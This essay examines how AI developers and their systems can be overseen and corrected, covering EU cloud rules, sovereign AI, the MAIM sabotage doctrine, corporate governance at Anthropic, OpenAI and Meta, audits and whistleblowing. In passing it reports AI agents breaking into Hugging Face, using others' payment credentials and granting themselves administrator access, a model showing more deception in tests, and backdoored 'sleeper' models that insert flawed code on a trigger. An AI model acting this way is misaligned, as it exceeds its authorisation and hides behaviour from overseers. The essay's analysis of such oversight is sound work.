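The European Union went further on December 8, 2026, when the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services the law has covered, and they have six months to comply. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their nearly two decades of market leadership and the technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave. In June, the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) said that AI tools and partnerships were now decisive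 in customers' choice of cloud.

The EU's designation of AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act may change less than it seems to. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* that the two companies must now let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't comply. But legislators wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits the sector. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon also plans to appeal.

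The EU's Data Act applies to cloud providers more broadly. It will abolish switching fees from 2027 and forbids technical, contractual and organizational obstacles to leaving, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. These rules could let an authority act on weaker evidence by making it less disruptive to stop an AI system, but they don't give anyone a new power to stop one.

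American antitrust rulings have mostly concerned markets older than AI. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He banned exclusive deals for its Gemini app but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and both sides appealed in early 2026. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025. In November 2025, another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to break up Meta. An FTC investigation of Microsoft, opened in 2024, is more relevant to AI infrastructure because it covers cloud computing and AI, but an investigation can only require a company to hand over information.

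### Several suppliers and public compute

Governments are also large customers, so they can split their purchases among several companies without waiting for a court. In 2021, the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone. The next year, it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025, it signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When it had a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, it had other developers to turn to.

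A second supplier is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. A hospital that uses Claude through both Amazon and Google is still exposed to any fault in Claude. The hospital also has to practice switching suppliers. Kirkwood notes that a Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026, disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing. An organization that had a contract with another cloud but had never tested it would have had little protection.

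Publicly owned compute could provide a fallback that no company controls, but it is still small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which is about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025. The EU plans to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If those chips were as fast as an H100, five sites together would have 29% as much compute as OpenAI had then. Newer chips would raise that figure, but OpenAI's compute is also growing.

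A government could use machines on this scale to let independent researchers test models, or to keep a few essential services running while a commercial system was off. The backup wouldn't need to be a frontier model, since an older one may be good enough to sort emergency calls for a week. The government couldn't use these machines to restrain a frontier developer.

### Europe's reaction to the June cutoff

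In June 2026, just before a G7 summit, the US ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reported that Western allies arrived unsettled and that the order had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". The order also strengthened the case for "sovereign AI", a loose name for programs that give a country more control over the AI it uses.

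In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Reiners (2026) argues that the fear was overblown. Reiners describes the order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak, issued by officials whose only available tool was export controls, and argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without telling its most profitable companies to cut off their customers.

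That is probably right about the motive, but European users still lost the models. The prospect of harming an American company also didn't prevent the June order. Reiners reports that when the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, visited Washington to join a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, he asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but didn't get even an informal promise.

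Reiners wants the United States to give that guarantee, partly because Europeans might otherwise turn to Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. If Europeans ran copies of these models on their own machines, neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch them off, but the developers couldn't recall a dangerous copy either.

### What domestic ownership can secure

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country could control every layer of its AI, because minerals, chips, networks and data all have chokepoints in different places. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases among suppliers and allies, and insists on systems that work together. Amazon, Google,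 Microsoft and Taiwan's TSMC are among Brookings' donors, and all benefit when countries keep buying from abroad. The report says that donations did not influence its findings, and the findings fit what is known about the supply chain.

Countries achieve only "partial sovereignty" over AI, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. France supports its own developer, Mistral, and some chip designers, but still uses American chips. India builds models for its own languages while relying on Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Chinese company Zhipu sells governments "sovereign" systems that run on local machines but keep the buyer dependent on Chinese technology. According to consensusdrift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have imported American AI infrastructure on a large scale while building up national companies.

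Such programs often mix together two kinds of sovereignty that the engineer Sergio Cruzes distinguishes in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Legal sovereignty means ownership and jurisdiction, while operational sovereignty means being able to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out. Operational sovereignty is close to correction capacity. The table applies the distinction to three things a country might own.

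| What the country owns | What this secures | What it doesn't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chips | Access for inspectors and police; machines that keep running if a foreign cloud company withdraws | Replacement chips, spare parts and software updates |
| A national model | The ability to retrain, restrict or stop it | Abilities that match the frontier, or any control over foreign models |
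| A copy of a foreign open model | Use of the model even if its developer objects | Future versions, or a way to stop other people's copies |

Building enough AI infrastructure is hard. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The paper's financial model suggests that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. In the model, a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The paper concludes that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) cites scholars who consider total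 AI sovereignty an illusion and resilience to outside shocks a more realistic goal.

France's experience with cloud computing shows that ownership can achieve little without customers. In 2012, the state backed two domestic cloud companies: Cloudwatt, which belonged mainly to Orange and Thales, and Numergy, which belonged mainly to SFR and Bull. Each was to have €225 million in capital, a third of it from the state. They competed for the same few customers, and the government bought little from them. SFR absorbed Numergy, and Orange took over Cloudwatt in 2015 and closed it in 2020. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected America's biggest technology companies to spend $670 billion on data centers in 2026, a rate that would use up the two French companies' combined planned capital in about eight hours. But lack of money wasn't the whole problem, since the French company OVH grew into one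 of Europe's largest cloud providers outside the scheme.

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, worries about what would happen if such programs succeeded. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset have reasons to put it under security agencies and favored companies, so a country could escape dependence on foreigners while its own citizens lost what influence they had. Frazier also expects rivals to respond in kind, which would speed up an arms race. Among other things, he proposes that governments put perhaps 5% of their military AI budgets into public-interest endowments, protected from political pressure as a central bank is. Public compute would need similar protection, because it is supposed to help people check officials who could otherwise turn it off.

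### Few owners or many

Frazier's worry is part of a wider dilemma about how concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure should be. Concentrated ownership makes AI easier to inspect and stop, but also more rewarding to capture. Spreading ownership makes capture harder, but it gives the owners more reason to race each other, and a stop order has to work in more places.

Having more developers makes it harder to stop all of them, but also harder for one group to take control of frontier AI. Suppose an authority needs every frontier developer to stop, and each has an independent 95% chance of stopping in time. The order fails 5% of the time with one developer, 23% of the time with five and 92% of the time with fifty. Now suppose a group trying to seize power has an independent 10% chance of capturing each developer. If there is only one developer, the group has a 10% chance of controlling all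 frontier AI, but if there are five, its chance of capturing at least three is only about 0.9%. That protection largely disappears if all five depend on the same cloud company or will obey the same president.

Advocates of concentration emphasize the danger of a race to build AI. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can move faster by skimping on safety. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know how far along the others are. A single team has no competitors, so it doesn't need to skimp on safety to win. For similar reasons, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that one multinational institution should have the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI.

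In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western developers of AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) would be a mistake. They argue that separate projects can check one another, whereas the head of a merged project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI. Merging also wouldn't end the race with China, and might intensify it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *My techno-optimism* (2023), arguing for defensive technologies such as better cybersecurity, so that the world could cope with many powerful actors without needing one to guard the rest.

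The table compares three ways of arranging frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the AI | Who can stop the people in charge | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised project | The project's leaders and the governments that supervise it | Courts and legislatures, if they can see what is happening inside | Leaders use the only frontier AI against their supervisors |
| Several regulated companies | Each developer, its cloud provider and the regulator | Courts and regulators, with help from rival companies | Companies race, or they all depend on one supplier |
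| Wide distribution | Each owner, but only for its own copies | Other owners, mostly by defending themselves | A dangerous model keeps running somewhere |

Today's arrangement is closest to the second, though the regulators are weak and openly available models trail the frontier by some months. The second also looks the most promising of the three for correction, because an authority needs to reach only a few companies and customers have alternatives. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June, its customers could still use older Claude models or switch to OpenAI or Google.

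Several companies are safer than one only if each can operate without the others, and most frontier developers buy chips made by TSMC. Regulators who only count developers could miss that dependence. A single project might be safer if racing between developers turned out to be the main danger, provided its supervisors had independent ways to stop it and their own AI to inspect it. No existing proposal has shown how supervisors could keep those powers once the project's AI was much more capable than theirs.

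### Deterrence by sabotage

All three arrangements assume that some authority can give orders to the developers, but no authority can give orders to both the United States and China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could take its place, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

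Suppose one country is close to building AI far more capable than people. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have reason to stop the project early. They could start by spying on the project and then covertly corrupt the training. If that failed, they could hack the power supply or cooling, or as a last resort bomb the data center. A country that expected this response would have little to gain from an open bid for dominance.

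Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think major powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance which projects would provoke which responses. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals verify what a project is doing.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack a project before it has harmed anyone. The attacker would have to judge from outside whether a training run was ordinary or a bid for dominance. If each side started 20 harmless large runs a year and the other misread 5% of them, each would have about one false alarm a year. Bids for dominance may become even harder to recognize, because some frontier models now need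 less compute than regulators expected and a company can improve its algorithms without building anything that a satellite could see.

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centers may also not be believable, in which case a determined government will go ahead with its project. Carrying out the threat could start a war and might still only delay the project, since the target could keep copies of the weights elsewhere and resume work within months. Attacks on shared data centers would also cut off hospitals and other customers unconnected to the project.

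Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone publishes a doctrine for it, and that clear warnings are safer than surprises. That is a good argument for talking to rivals but a less convincing one for relying on sabotage, because a rival government that disables a project answers to its own leaders, not to the people the AI affects. The threat could also make correction at home harder. A government that expects sabotage has reason to scatter its data centers, protect them from outside interference and keep their work secret, which would make them harder for its own courts and inspectors to reach.

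## Limits set by company charters, outside audits and rules for AI models

An AI company can also limit itself by letting an independent body choose its directors, training its models to refuse certain orders, admitting outside auditors or promising to delay its next model. These limits keep the company's leaders open to correction only if someone else can enforce them when the leaders object.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

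Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, describes how two groups divide control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

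The founders' share gives them no claim on profits, and new stock can't dilute it, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but would keep the founders' share and its 50.1% of the vote. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If they can't form a majority, the share follows the public's votes. It expires once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

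At Anthropic, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders therefore can't choose a majority of the board. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters, so their influence comes mainly from their contracts.

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to switch off a model and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, they couldn't order it themselves, because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect, and the board could then instruct or dismiss Amodei. This process is probably quick enough to settle a dispute about whether to train or release a model, but too slow to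 stop one that is attacking a hospital.

A vacancy could remove the trust's majority on the board. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with one of the trust's four seats vacant, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

The trust may also be easier to overrule than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold a special class of voting shares, side with them. Some of the trust's powers are hard to judge from outside. Shortly before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

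The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from the founders but means no outsider can replace trustees who neglect their job. They include a former head of the Federal Reserve, a physicist and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may therefore depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

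Shareholders' one other remedy is to sue. Delaware law lets owners of at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation do so if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. But courts usually give directors wide discretion, and people without shares can't bring this kind of suit, even if a model has harmed them.

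### OpenAI's foundation and Meta's founder

OpenAI gives a nonprofit more formal power than Anthropic gives its trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, and its safety committee can block company actions that affect safety and security, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the board approved a dangerous model, nearly the same people would have to reverse that decision.

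OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Four days after the firing, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal power to fire him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

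If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, a mass resignation would be a weaker threat in a dispute between the board and the chief executive. Whoever controlled the accounts used to instruct those systems might win. A board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive would then need a way to cut off that person's access at once.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI's directors with those of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales in Israel by not renewing a license there. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights.

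Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because, when they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust. Fried told Gioino that this power would keep the trustees from going too far. It may reassure investors, but it is a weakness in a body meant to stop a dangerous model, because investors have the most reason to dissolve the trust when stopping the model would cost them the most money.

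The attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise OpenAI, and they don't depend on Altman for their jobs. When the company restructured in October 2025, they required its Foundation to focus on safety. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask them to relax the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

At Meta, no trust or foundation can overrule the founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He owns roughly 13% of the shares, nearly all of a class with ten votes each. If the other 87% have one vote each, he has about 60% of the votes, enough to elect and remove every director. Linford reports that in October 2026 Meta announced plans to sell up to $60 billion of new non-voting shares, so it can raise money without weakening his control. Only courts, regulators and people whose cooperation Meta needs could overrule him.

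### What companies tell their models to do

Companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, which it revised in December 2025. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it, with the revised version guiding development from 2027.

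| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Claude must not seek power in unauthorized ways | Models must not gather compute, data or credentials as a goal in itself | Models must fail a task rather than work around the rules |
| Shutdown | Claude may object, but not resist through deception, sabotage or escape | Models must not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown | Models must accept shutdown |
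| Helping someone seize power | Claude must refuse to help anyone gain extreme, illegitimate control, including Anthropic | Models must not help undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life | Human control ranks above finishing a task |

OpenAI's rule on resources covers only part of the problem, because agents may gather resources as a means to another goal, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The Model Spec addresses such cases with a separate rule that agents must stay within a scope of work that people have agreed to.

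Anthropic's constitution is the most explicit of the three about the company's own leaders. It compares Claude to soldiers and officials who have made illegitimate seizures of power harder by refusing to cooperate. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. But the constitution covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers generally and not some specialized models, which an executive planning to misuse AI would have good reason to choose.

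Microsoft's priority on human control is useful against a model that ignores people, but it helps against an executive who misuses a model only if the code also specifies which humans should have control.

### Whether models follow the rules

Models follow their developers' rules unevenly. In the 2025 study SpecEval, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules. They found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. Another 2025 study, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, gave twelve models over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. OpenAI's models broke its Model Spec much more often when they disagreed with one another, which suggests that parts of it were ambiguous or contradictory. Both studies mainly covered ordinary conversations, so they provide little evidence of how a model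 would react to an attempted coup.

The incidents of 2026 are more worrying because the models were working as agents. Claude Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials, and OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator access. Both behaviors conflict with the companies' published rules, although the developers had switched off some safeguards.

A failed test can lead a company to hold a model back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the newspaper reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so its leaders could have released the model anyway.

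### Obedience and refusal

A fully obedient model will help even a chief executive who defies a court. A model that refuses illegitimate orders could prevent this. But if it could also resist retraining whenever it thought an order was wrong, nobody could correct its mistakes about what was legitimate.

Anthropic's constitution tries to avoid this dilemma by separating refusal from resistance. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still accept shutdown and retraining. People could then correct a model that had refused by mistake. However, a determined leader could switch to a model without the rule or retrain Claude to comply, which could be done much faster than retraining a reluctant soldier.

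A model's refusal constrains its company's leaders only if they can't remove the rule behind it without other people's agreement. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that stops even senior executives from using models without safeguards. They also want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone get around that security or build secret loyalties into a model. These measures would be stronger if retraining a model required approval from someone the chief executive couldn't fire.

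The model also has to recognize an illegitimate order, which may be difficult because an executive could invent a legal justification or divide a plan into harmless-looking tasks. The Claude model that attacked a real company similarly misjudged what it was allowed to do, because it assumed the company was part of an exercise.

Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose a company's models receive a million sensitive instructions a year, ten of which are part of an attempt to seize power. If the models refuse nine of those ten and wrongly refuse one in a thousand legitimate instructions, they will refuse about 1,000 legitimate instructions. Fewer than 1% of the refusals would be justified, and staff might get used to overriding them. If the executive who gave an order also decided whether to override the refusal, the nine justified refusals would achieve nothing, so someone independent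 would have to review at least the most serious cases.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. This is reasonable while models misread situations so often, because a false accusation could ruin someone's career. But it means that when a model rightly refuses a request, people who could investigate may never find out, unless the company keeps a record that its leaders can't hide.

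### Audits for hidden loyalties

An auditor can look for rules that a company has removed or loyalties that someone has hidden, but testing a model's behavior may not be enough to find them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior, and an auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have seen no sign of it. A model loyal to a chief executive might show that loyalty only after a particular phrase or during a political crisis.

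Deeper access makes such loyalties easier to find. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a model's hidden objective. The one team that failed was limited to questioning the model from outside. But the experiment was easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody was trying to stop them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model. Because a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to models it helps train, auditors would also need access to each new generation and to the AI systems that helped train it. The company's leaders control all of this access, and an audit they can end when it becomes inconvenient won't catch them.

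Logs of internal use could reveal some abuse before it reached a model. A useful log would record who used which model, how much compute they used and whether anyone had switched off the model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about how they use their compute. An auditor could then notice that one executive was using a tenth of the company's machines on an unexplained project, without reading every conversation. However, the executive must not be able to edit the log. A copy held by an outside body would help. Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on cloud providers, whose usage records would also help. Google couldn't produce such an independent record for machines it owns.

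These safeguards can disappear if the leaders who agreed to them change their minds. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but note that leaders can't remove government oversight on their own. They also think safeguards might deter a seizure of power by making it look too difficult.

### The White House Accord

The US government has asked companies to accept outside audits but hasn't required them by law. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

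This order of events leaves the auditors without agreed standards for their first month. More importantly, a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Financial auditing had this problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year, Congress made auditors of listed companies answer to a committee of independent directors instead of to executives, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Similar rules would make the Accord a much stronger check, especially if auditors could report a serious problem directly to the government.

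The government could pressure a company that ignores the Accord by withholding contracts or using export controls as it did against Anthropic in June. But officials would choose whom to punish for breaking a voluntary promise, so a company the White House favors might go unpunished. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's compute, are not among the six companies.

### Staff as a check

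Employees are often the first people outside the leadership to see a problem. California's SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate it. It also requires developers to provide a way to report concerns anonymously. The protection doesn't cover other staff, and private evaluators aren't on the law's list of recipients for these reports.

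On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.

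OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and it can't let each employee decide which ones to disclose. But if the company alone decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, it can control what the evaluator finds.

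An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in such a case without publishing it. Evaluators and companies could also agree in advance on what staff may discuss, and let employees take disputes to someone outside management. Without these measures, researchers may keep quiet even if OpenAI is right about these three, because they can't tell which conversations might get them fired.

### Delays and limits that companies can reverse

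Company leaders sometimes restrain themselves without pressure from a court or regulator. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

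These are real disadvantages for a company in a close race. Five weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

Amodei could also cancel the delay. The four directors elected by the trust could try to hold him to it, but no outside authority can enforce it. Shareholders could perhaps sue if he had misled them about the company's plans, but openly changing those plans isn't necessarily misleading.

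Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal on the same day. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. An agreement could make restraint easier, because no company would have to slow down alone. But competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies might need the government's permission.

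They would also have to agree on what to measure. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of six is about as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among six equally likely options. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but warned that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

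A company can abandon even a clear promise if nobody else can enforce it. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could make their own promises harder to abandon by giving an outside body the power to enforce them. For example, a contract could require a cloud provider to withhold the machines for a large training run until an independent auditor confirms that the safeguards are in place. The contract would have to prevent the company and the provider from simply agreeing to drop that condition.
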